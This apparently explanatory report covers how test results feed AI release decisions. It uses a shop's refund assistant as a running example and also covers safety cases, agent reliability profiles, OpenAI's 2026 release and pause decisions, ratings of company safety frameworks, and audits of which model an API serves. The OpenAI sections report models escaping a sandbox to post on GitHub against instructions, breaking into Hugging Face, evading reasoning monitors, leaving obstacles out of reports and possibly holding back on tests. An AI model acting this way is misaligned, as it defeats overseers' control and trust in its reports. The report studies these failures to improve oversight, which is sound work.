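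The shop's main claim could be that forbidden refunds will cost it no more than $120,000 a month. It would support this with the 3,000 clean conversations, a check that the test requests resemble current ones, the $100 cap on refunds, and a plan for staff to review conversations after release. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, the grader may miss most forbidden promises. The team can respond by measuring the grader's sensitivity, changing the system, or assessing the remaining risk and asking the manager to accept it.

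The method exposes assumptions that a score leaves out. But the developer usually writes the argument for its own product, and a weak step can be hard to notice in a long document. If the main claim depends on four independent claims and the team is 90% sure of each, the team should be only about 66% sure that all four hold.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how a safety case can fall short. Google DeepMind argued that its models could not scheme. It acknowledged important defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that nobody can accept the remaining risk while defeaters stay unmitigated. They also found no analysis of how much confidence each claim needed. They recommend that developers identify the weakest parts of their own case, and that reviewers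 make their own assessment of the weakest parts before reading the developer's.

Even a well-organised safety case needs a source for its tolerated level. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example case with a target of 1 in 10,000. The case's list of defeaters includes the objection, still open, that this target has no derivation or confidence assessment. The list at least makes the gap easy to find, which a pass mark alone would not.

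### From a good demonstration to regular use

Companies that deploy models in their own products often start with a pilot. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) proposes that so many pilots stall because companies judge them by one standard and regular use by another. A single correct answer can impress a steering committee, but it doesn't show whether the system would give the same answer again, whether its citations exist, or whether its stated confidence helps predict its errors.

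Ahuja tested this with six kinds of document work from regulated finance, such as extracting fund terms and reconciling account balances. Four models did each task with three set-ups, for a total of 72 configurations, and repeated every case three times. In the simplest set-up, the model only had to do the task. In another, it also had to cite its sources, state its confidence and decline when the document gave no answer. The most elaborate set-up added a second pass in which the model checked its own work.

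To pass the demonstration standard, a configuration had to get everything right in one run on one case. The production standard had four parts:

- at least 99% of the items correct across all cases and repeats;
- identical output for identical input;
- at least 95% of the cited passages present in the source;
- stated confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, with a score of at least 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing.

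Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the demonstration standard, but only 32 passed the production standard. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration standard, 22 were not accurate enough for production, and 2 of those had no other problem. The other 3 failed only because their answers changed between runs.

Some gap was inevitable, because the production standard repeats the demonstration's accuracy test on more cases and adds further requirements. The size of the gap depends on the limits, which Ahuja says reflect one practitioner's view. Four of the six tasks also used artificial documents that were cleaner than real ones, so the true gap may be larger.

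The more useful result for a manager is how much checking people still have to do. If the firm tolerates errors in 1% of the items, someone has to check everything the simplest set-up produces, because it doesn't indicate which answers are doubtful. With citations and stated confidence, people had to check 49% of the output. The second pass reduced this to 44%, but each task took about twice as long. Ahuja set the confidence cut-offs on half of the cases and tested them on the other half. The error limit held in 17 of 20 configurations with citations and in 16 of 20 with the second pass. Ahuja concludes that only the second pass breaks the limit, but the results differ by a single configuration.

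Averages would have misled a buyer here too. One open-weight model scored 92.7% across all tasks but only 31.9% on reconciling balances. It could guess whether an account balanced but rarely found the right discrepancy.

### Firms that decline to turn scores into a verdict

Some evaluation teams don't set a release rule because they don't trust their thresholds yet. Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a method from Thumbtack, an online marketplace, in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*. They tested an agent that answers business questions from company data, with 50 questions, two model configurations and three runs each. They first check that each run was valid, so a broken login doesn't count as a bad answer, and report missing verdicts separately instead of counting them as failures.

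The faster configuration gave up early in 73% of its runs. The slower one never did, but on 41 of the 50 questions it chose different data or interpreted the question differently between runs. Kolli and colleagues call their method "a decision framework rather than a validated release policy". They want experts to calibrate the thresholds before anyone uses them to block a release.

Their results support this caution. The slower configuration contradicted its own data in 11 of 150 runs, compared with 8 for the faster one, so it would fail a simple "no worse" rule. But it gave answers based on real data in about 110 runs, while the faster one did so in only about 32. If all the contradictions came from those runs, the rate was 10% for the slower configuration and 25% for the faster one. Before the team sees the results, it has to decide which of these figures the rule will use.

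*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a bank issue a profile for each agent, with a claim about how the agent behaves within stated limits. The bank would set minimum levels before testing and report each result separately, with no composite score. If the agent missed a safety minimum, the bank couldn't issue the profile, however good the agent's average performance.

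One of their examples is an agent that examines alerts about possible financial crime. It may read case files, draft a report and recommend what to do, but a human analyst has to approve the outcome. The agent must never attempt to close a case, contact a customer or file a report with the authorities, and it must not invent facts in its drafts.

The example doesn't specify how many test runs the bank needs, which Hsu and colleagues list among their open questions. If the agent attempts nothing forbidden in 30 independent runs, the usual 95% upper bound on its rate of forbidden attempts is still 9.5%. Their paper is a working draft, and they describe building profiles for real agents as the next step. A profile is only evidence for a decision, and the bank still has to decide through its governance process how much risk to accept.

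### Conditions that come with a release

Whoever approves a release should state what the approval covers. The shop might allow the assistant to answer questions about orders and returns and to pay refunds of up to $100, while staff handle warranty disputes and recalled products. Hsu and colleagues recommend listing forbidden actions as well as permitted ones. The list should match what the software can do, because a refund tool that can't pay more than $100 is a stronger safeguard than an instruction not to.

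The shop can begin by sending a small share of its traffic to the assistant, say 1%, or 20,000 conversations a month. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it should expect about 20 forbidden promises a month, at a cost of $1,200. The College of Policing advises police forces to lock the version before it is used in real work, and to develop improvements separately.

Monitoring needs its own criterion, which is subject to the same two kinds of error. Suppose staff grade 1,000 random conversations a week, and the manager turns off the refund tool if they find four or more forbidden promises. If the true rate of forbidden promises is 0.1%, the manager will turn the tool off in 2% of weeks, or about once a year. If the rate jumps to 1%, the check has a 99% chance of detecting the change in the first week. But if the rate doubles to 0.2%, detection takes seven weeks on average, and at full traffic the assistant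 will have made more than 6,000 forbidden promises by then.

Human approval needs checking too, because staff who see hundreds of correct refund proposals may start to approve them without reading them. Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at how long approvals take and how often staff reject or edit a proposal. A company can also insert harmless errors to see whether staff notice, as long as it blocks the resulting actions before they take effect. If staff approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate.

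The decision should also name the changes that require a new test. For the shop, these could include:

- a new model version, system prompt or tool;
- a higher refund limit or a new type of request;
- the removal of a safeguard;
- a change in the returns policy;
- a new grader.

The grader belongs on the list because graders that look capable can differ widely. Zeloni and colleagues compared two models as graders on a public benchmark of answers based on documents. One scored 0.78 at separating sound answers from unsound ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The cheaper one scored 0.60, though its output was always in the correct format. Zeloni and colleagues therefore require revalidation whenever the grading model changes.

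Not every change needs a full retest, but Hsu and colleagues say it is still an open question which ones do. In their examples, a profile expires after a month even if nothing changes. A fixed expiry date guards against changes that nobody noticed, but each retest is another chance to hold back an acceptable assistant by mistake. If the shop applied the 3,000-test rule every month, an assistant with a failure rate of 0.01% would have a 97% chance of being held at least once in a year. If the rule instead used 6,300 conversations and allowed two failures, the chance would be 27%.

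Finally, the shop needs something to roll back to. The manager can turn off the assistant in a minute, but this helps customers only if enough human agents are still available to answer them. If the shop plans to return to an earlier configuration instead, it has to make sure the provider still offers the old model.

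## How AI companies have used test results in release decisions

At the shop, one manager reads the results and decides. A frontier laboratory makes the same choice under a published safety policy, with more people involved and much more at stake if the tests missed something. OpenAI explained four such decisions in public between July and November 2026:

| Model | Decision | What OpenAI had found |
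|---|---|---|
| An unnamed model for long tasks | Paused inside the company, then restored (disclosed on 20 July) | It worked around restrictions, which the tests before internal use had missed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released with limits on 3 September | It could break into well-protected systems, but it kept to its permissions better than its predecessor |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Held back in September | It didn't keep to its permissions, or report on its work, well enough |
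| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Released on 17 November | Some results were worse than GPT-6 Astra's |

### Who decides, and on what documents

OpenAI first published its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 to plan its response as models gained dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and improving AI itself. The framework's two relevant capability thresholds are High and Critical.

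OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine the case, and a board committee oversees the work. During research, OpenAI mainly tries to keep the model inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. During internal use, it focuses on testing the model's alignment and monitoring what the model does for staff. After release, it also has to stop customers from misusing the model.

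The system card is the public document behind a release. OpenAI wants something closer to a safety case for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

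In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a second policy, for regulators, to explain how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two policies may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the one for regulators depends on legal limits for computing power. A claim of compliance with OpenAI's framework therefore needs to specify which framework it means.

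*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A day later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks after that, OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra fit for release under the framework. The rewrite may well make the rules stricter, but release criteria should be set before testing, and outsiders can only check that they were by comparing dated versions of the framework.

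### What the written policies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process.

Each criterion has a checklist. One, for example, asks whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, if only in words. The researchers gave 0% if a policy didn't mention the matter, 50% if it covered the matter with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary answer. "We may consider" earned less than "we will". One researcher did the first scoring for three areas and another did governance, and two more then reviewed all 780 scores. These are some of the results:

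| | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practice combined | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues calculated the last row by taking the highest score any company had earned on each criterion. A company that copied all of its rivals' best commitments would therefore score 51%, nearly three times the median. This helps answer the objection that stronger commitments are impractical, since at least one company has already made each of them. The 51% is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favors those where the scorers were generous.

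Stelling and colleagues found that most of the policies were vague about who had the final say on a release or could veto it. Only Anthropic documented a role resembling an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Google DeepMind was the only company whose policy covered all four risk areas the researchers looked for (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research). It lost points elsewhere for leaving itself discretion, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

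Companies are weakest at stating how much risk they will tolerate, which is what matters most for a release criterion. Every company scored below 25% on this. Their thresholds often rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure whether a model has crossed them. The shop's limit of "0.1% of conversations" may be a poor one, but the manager can at least check whether the assistant meets it.

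The study scores documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents suggest. xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. A policy also earns points for having a threshold, even if the threshold is far too high. The rankings also depend on what is scored: Meta comes out just ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, while another assessment that also looked at conduct and research put Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for every score. Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, so the score doesn't apply to the current policy.

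A low score means the public can hold a company to less, though it doesn't measure danger. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the policies work better as tools for a company's own planning than as promises to outsiders. The law may make this worse. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, which gives the developer a reason to make promises that are easy to keep.

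### A model that misbehaved after its tests

OpenAI's first decision concerned a model that customers had never used. The model can work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI tested it, gave some staff monitored access, and then withdrew that access because of what the model did.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* describes two of the incidents. In one, researchers asked the model to speed up the training of a small language model and told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions called for posting results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent over an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and posted the results on GitHub. In the other, the model learned that other models had solved the problem it was working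 on and tried to access their private submissions.

In an announcement quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, OpenAI says that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit such a barrier, but this one often kept trying. That explains how the tests could have missed the problem. If a test of the GitHub task had ended after half an hour, it would have recorded that the model hadn't left its sandbox. That result would have been correct, and more half-hour runs would not have changed it. The test distribution was wrong, which was easy to overlook because the requests could be realistic while the runs were too short.

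OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks entire sessions and can stop them. It then restored staff access. The Indian Express' account doesn't include the model's failure rate before or after these changes, or the result OpenAI required on the new tests before restoring access.

The case supports OpenAI's practice of releasing in stages, since limited use revealed the fault before it reached customers. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, is less reassuring. The day after disclosing the pause, OpenAI reported that other models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a test flight crashing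 onto people who weren't aboard. If an unreleased model can harm outsiders, deciding just before public release is too late. Internal use needs its own criterion, and OpenAI now has one. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, models of that class must pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely, and failing can block internal deployment.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

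On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company extended its strictest monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools, and that many Astra workloads stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain capability, because the company restricts its own work while it is unsure.

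By 1 September, OpenAI was sure enough to say that Astra had crossed the line. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

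Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

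These examples involve a browser and an operating system, but the first condition refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI's experts had to judge that success on a few hard targets meant success on many. Their judgement was cautious, and one real attack is much better evidence of ability than any benchmark average. The benchmark results are also for Astra with special access for security work, and most customers get a more restricted configuration.

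To release the model, OpenAI had to claim that attackers would not get this help and that Astra would not do harm by itself. Its stated criterion, which included no number, was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

On a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the test requests were deliberately hard, so this isn't a forecast of real attacks. The calculation does show why OpenAI can't rely on refusals alone. The company also uses classifiers that look for misuse, stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and restrictions on access.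 The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without those extra safeguards, to measure one layer at a time. A test of all the layers together would be closest to the release decision.

The rest of the evidence concerns Astra's own conduct. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and placed tempting targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the test's infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper confidence bound on Astra's rate.

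The meaning of a clean result also depends on whether Astra was trained on tasks like those in the test. If it was, the result shows that the training worked on such tasks, but shows much less about new ones. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify how this test relates to Astra's training and to the break-in, and added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The correction was good, but it came after the release decision, and anyone who had relied on the first version would have missed it.

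### Fewer flags from a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI also ran a deployment simulation with over 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview gives the ratio but not the counts. Chance couldn't explain counts of 1,000 and 2,000, but if the counts were 10 and 20, two equally well-behaved models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

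OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. In tests where OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The drop in flags may therefore be partly due to a less sensitive monitor.

If the monitor caught 80% of serious misbehaviour by Sol but only 40% by Astra, Astra would get half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often. A drop in sensitivity that large seems unlikely, because the monitors check actions as well as reasoning, and a model that can hide something when told to may not do so unprompted. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better. But a company that wants to use the halved number of flags as evidence should measure the monitor's sensitivity on the new model.

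OpenAI weighed all this and released Astra with limits. The model went first to a small set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was due to reach paying ChatGPT users and developers within days. Only a small group of testers kept access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. OpenAI also monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools and can stop the model partway.

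Those limits would affect a company like the shop. OpenAI warns that the monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may get a chance to review the action, but a task run through the programming interface stops. If the shop's assistant ran on Astra and the monitor wrongly stopped 1 conversation in 10,000 (an invented rate), it would stop 200 conversations a month, some halfway through a refund. The developer's safeguard is part of the shop's configuration, so the shop has to test with it switched on.

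### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2

OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model in the series. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its scope and authorisation, and in how it reported its work to users. Her statement is quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

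According to Jain, a model that treats every obstacle as a limit on its authority will give up on work it could properly finish, which OpenAI calls laziness, but a model that pushes on may bypass a deliberate restriction. Although GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, this did not make up for its shortfall in respecting restrictions, and OpenAI held it back.

A decision to hold back a model is also some evidence that a company's release criterion affects its decisions. If a company has only ever released models, an outsider can't tell whether it applies a strict rule to good models or approves everything. But Jain's statement includes neither the pass mark nor the model's results, so although "didn't quite" suggests a near miss, only OpenAI can check how close the model came.

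The missing figures became more important seven weeks later. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch of the next two models to 17 November. Their system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length, lists several results that were no better than GPT-6 Astra's, or worse:

- Both models did about as well on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.
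- Their resistance to jailbreaks had declined in places, and OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests in response.
- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests.
- It was also better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back partly because of how it reported on its work, and then released two models that report obstacles less faithfully than GPT-6 Astra. These decisions could be consistent, because GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse at reporting, and it also exceeded its authority, which can do more damage. A "no worse than the last version" rule would have blocked GPT-6.2 on these results, so OpenAI must have applied some absolute standard or weighed the results against each other. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing OpenAI's standard for release or GPT-6.1's scores.

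For the shop, the change in reporting could matter more than any of the thresholds. An assistant that leaves out obstacles might tell a customer that it has dealt with the refund without mentioning that the payment tool returned an error. The manager can't tell from a statement about "most alignment tests" whether the assistant does this, but the team could easily check by making the refund tool fail on purpose.

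GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet. Five tests support Astra's High rating. Two check whether the model can find out why a research experiment failed and write a faster program for one of OpenAI's chips. The other three check whether it can train or improve other models. thezvi considers the tests too few for a full picture, but good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model.

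This threshold is relevant to the release process itself. In the system card, OpenAI describes how a model that does research could alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such work could look ordinary, pass human review, and weaken the tests for later models, which could affect every decision that relies on those tests.

### What critics object to

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the long-horizon model and describing its faults frankly, but criticizes the remedy. The blogger argues that if a model is willing to break its instructions whenever that helps it finish a task, each incident is a symptom of that willingness. Training away the GitHub incident and testing for it again can produce a perfect score while the willingness remains and shows up next time in a form that no test covers.

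If the retrained model also behaves better in situations unlike any of the incidents, the training has probably reached the cause. But the critic is right if each new model passes all the old tests and then surprises its developers in a new way. So far the evidence is mixed. Astra did better than its predecessor on a range of alignment tests, but GPT-6.1 Astra then fell short on staying within its authority, the same general fault OpenAI had tried to fix in July. On 20 September, a model in training got around a network restriction. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

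thezvi makes another objection about GPT-6.2. If models get better at recognising tests, an unchanged score may hide a decline. The same suspicion applies to tests of ability. OpenAI found little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. Another outside group, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. thezvi's best guess is that the model sensed the tests and held back.

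A deceptive model could explain why the groups disagree, but so could differences between their tests. The groups used different tasks, and even safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently. A cautious developer could still act on the suspicion of deception. OpenAI has begun to prepare for the Critical threshold in biology, although it judged GPT-6.2 to be only at High.

OpenAI has evidence that recognising a test can also have the reverse effect. Its paper *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings. Models that often reasoned about how someone would grade them respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising and suspects that the effect depends on what a model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model that thinks it is being tested on persistence might treat a warning as an obstacle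 to overcome. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use.

The test was more reliable for ranking models than for predicting a rate. This supports using it to compare a new model with its predecessor, as long as both recognise tests about equally often, which GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra apparently don't. The study also concerns warnings, and a model might behave quite differently when it has a chance to deceive its developers.

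The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set a level at which training must stop. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the decision to deploy. It would make sense to extend it to deployment, since the people who approve a release rely on the test results.

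### Why OpenAI combines several kinds of evidence

OpenAI argues for layers of checks rather than routine tests alone, because nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet. Each method can find problems that the others miss. Fixed tests show whether a known fault has returned and allow comparisons between models. Observation during training and use covers a wider range of tasks, including ones that no tester thought of. Automated adversaries search for faults that ordinary use would rarely reveal.

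IT之家 reports that OpenAI took the Hugging Face break-in as proof that a sandbox alone can't contain a highly capable model. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. Help Net Security describes a target of 30 minutes for raising an alert about a problem. Staff then have up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the workloads it covers.

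Combining verification methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three methods each miss a serious fault 20% of the time and their misses are independent, all three miss it in fewer than 1 case in 100. If all three miss it whenever the model hides its reasoning well, the combined miss rate could be as high as 20%, in which case the second and third methods add nothing. The reports on Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra give some reason to worry about shared failures, because monitors that read the models' reasoning serve as a safeguard during training, during internal use and after release, and also supply evidence for the release decision. OpenAI concludes from Astra's results that it needs ways to audit alignment that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

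A company could estimate how much its testing methods overlap in the faults they find by planting known faults in a model and recording which methods find each one. The result would be more useful to a decision-maker than another clean score from any single method. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let four outside groups examine its models and monitoring from within. One of them will study whether the existing safeguards would detect a model secretly working against its developers.

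## What outside auditors can confirm

The four outside groups that OpenAI has agreed to let in could try to confirm three things. They could check identity, meaning that the system people use is the one OpenAI tested. They could check that OpenAI ran its tests as it describes them. Or they could check a conclusion, for example that the safeguards are good enough for release. Auditors have good tools for checking identity and a few prototypes for checking test runs. They have to check conclusions using their own judgement and whatever access and time the developer gives them.

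The shop is also an outsider, because it sends text to a provider and gets text back. If the provider changed the model a week after the release test, nobody at the shop would know that its bound on forbidden promises no longer applied.

### Testing which model an API serves

A provider can save money by compressing a model's weights or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Asking the model what it is won't reliably reveal this. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models a system prompt telling them that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models' answers about themselves became much less reliable. Comparing replies word for word doesn't work either, because even when the model always chose its most probable token, replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy.

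Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the distributions of replies instead. Their test checks an API (the programming interface through which customers send requests) against a reference copy of the model:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Collect an average of ten replies per prompt from the reference copy and ten from the API, with the same settings.
2. Take pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
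3. Average these counts for pairs within the reference replies, for pairs within the API's replies, and for mixed pairs. Then calculate: distance = reference average + API average − 2 × mixed average.
4. Shuffle the replies between the two piles at random and recalculate the distance, many times over. If no more than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the API serves something different.

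If the reference replies and the API replies come from the same distribution, the average agreement is about the same within each set and between the two sets, so the distance is close to zero. Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two API replies at 16, and one reply from each set at 10. The distance is 12 + 16 − 2 × 10 = 8. If randomly shuffling replies between the sets rarely gives a distance above 2, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

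In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which many people would consider harmless. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama endpoints from nine companies and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 did.

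A flag shows only that the replies differ from the reference. The provider may have compressed the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its software, and the replies may still be good enough for the customer. (Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and anyone can repeat the test with the published code.)

If its model is closed, the shop can't get a reference copy, but it can save several hundred replies on the day of the release test and use those as the reference. The test then shows whether the service has changed since release, which is what the shop most needs to know.

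### Mixed traffic and honest differences

A dishonest provider could replace just some of the replies. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a full model with replies from a compressed version. When 20% came from the compressed version, the equality test flagged the mixture about as often as it would have flagged an honest provider.

Honest providers also choose their own temperature, add default system prompts or penalise repeated words, usually without documenting it. A test that treats these differences as cheating will raise false alarms, but loosening it to allow for them can let real substitutions through. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, found that two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, had no power to detect a 10% substitution once loosened in this way.

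The preprint's own method relies on an honest provider's settings shifting all the replies together, whereas a substitute model adds a few odd-looking replies. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each reply is under that model. The auditor then finds the temperature at which the replies as a group look normal, and counts those that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The endpoint fails if this count exceeds a limit. To set the limit, the auditor tries 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and uses the most lenient limit they produce.

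On 26 endpoints believed to be honest, the method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. These are some of its detection rates with 200 requests:

| Claimed model, and what replaced it | 5% of replies replaced | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (short replies) | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, by a cheaper sibling (longer replies) | 95% | 100% | 100% |
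| Qwen3.8-27B, by its previous release (short replies) | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| The same, with longer replies | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The same, but with the previous release hosted by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row shows that passing the audit does not rule out a substitution. The substitute was the same older model as in the row above, and only the host had changed, but the audit almost never detected it. Doubling the requests to 400 left the detection rate for a 10% substitution at zero.

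Repeating an audit helps when the detection rate is low but not zero. At a 33% detection rate, six independent audits would catch the provider at least once 91% of the time. But the honest endpoint with the most failures in that setting failed 3.5% of its audits, so six audits would give it a 19% chance of at least one false accusation. An auditor who plans to repeat the test should decide in advance how many failures count as a finding.

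### When the model is right and the settings are wrong

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers. They then tested 24 endpoints at three popular services with a fingerprint test, which sends crafted questions and finds the known model whose replies are most similar. Eleven endpoints failed. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

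Zhang and colleagues measured the fingerprint test's error rates on six endpoints they set up themselves, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. The test wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the advertised model 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. With a 3% false alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised models would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance can't explain eleven failures. The equality test missed 18.67% of the substitutions.

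The most useful result for a customer is that an endpoint can pass a fingerprint test and still perform much worse than the official API. Gemini-2.5-flash had the right fingerprint at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. A fingerprint test is designed to recognise the model and may well not detect a change in its other settings. The shop should therefore rerun part of its own release test as well as checking the model's identity.

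### Watching for changes

A customer who only wants to know whether something has changed can find out cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for services that return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and records the log probabilities. Any retraining or compression changes nearly all of a model's weights, so it usually shifts these figures even for a meaningless prompt. Running the test every hour for a year costs about 14 cents, compared with $146 for the equality test.

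Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, or about one every 14 months per endpoint. Nobody has confirmed these changes. Two of the providers the researchers asked didn't reply, and two others declined to give details.

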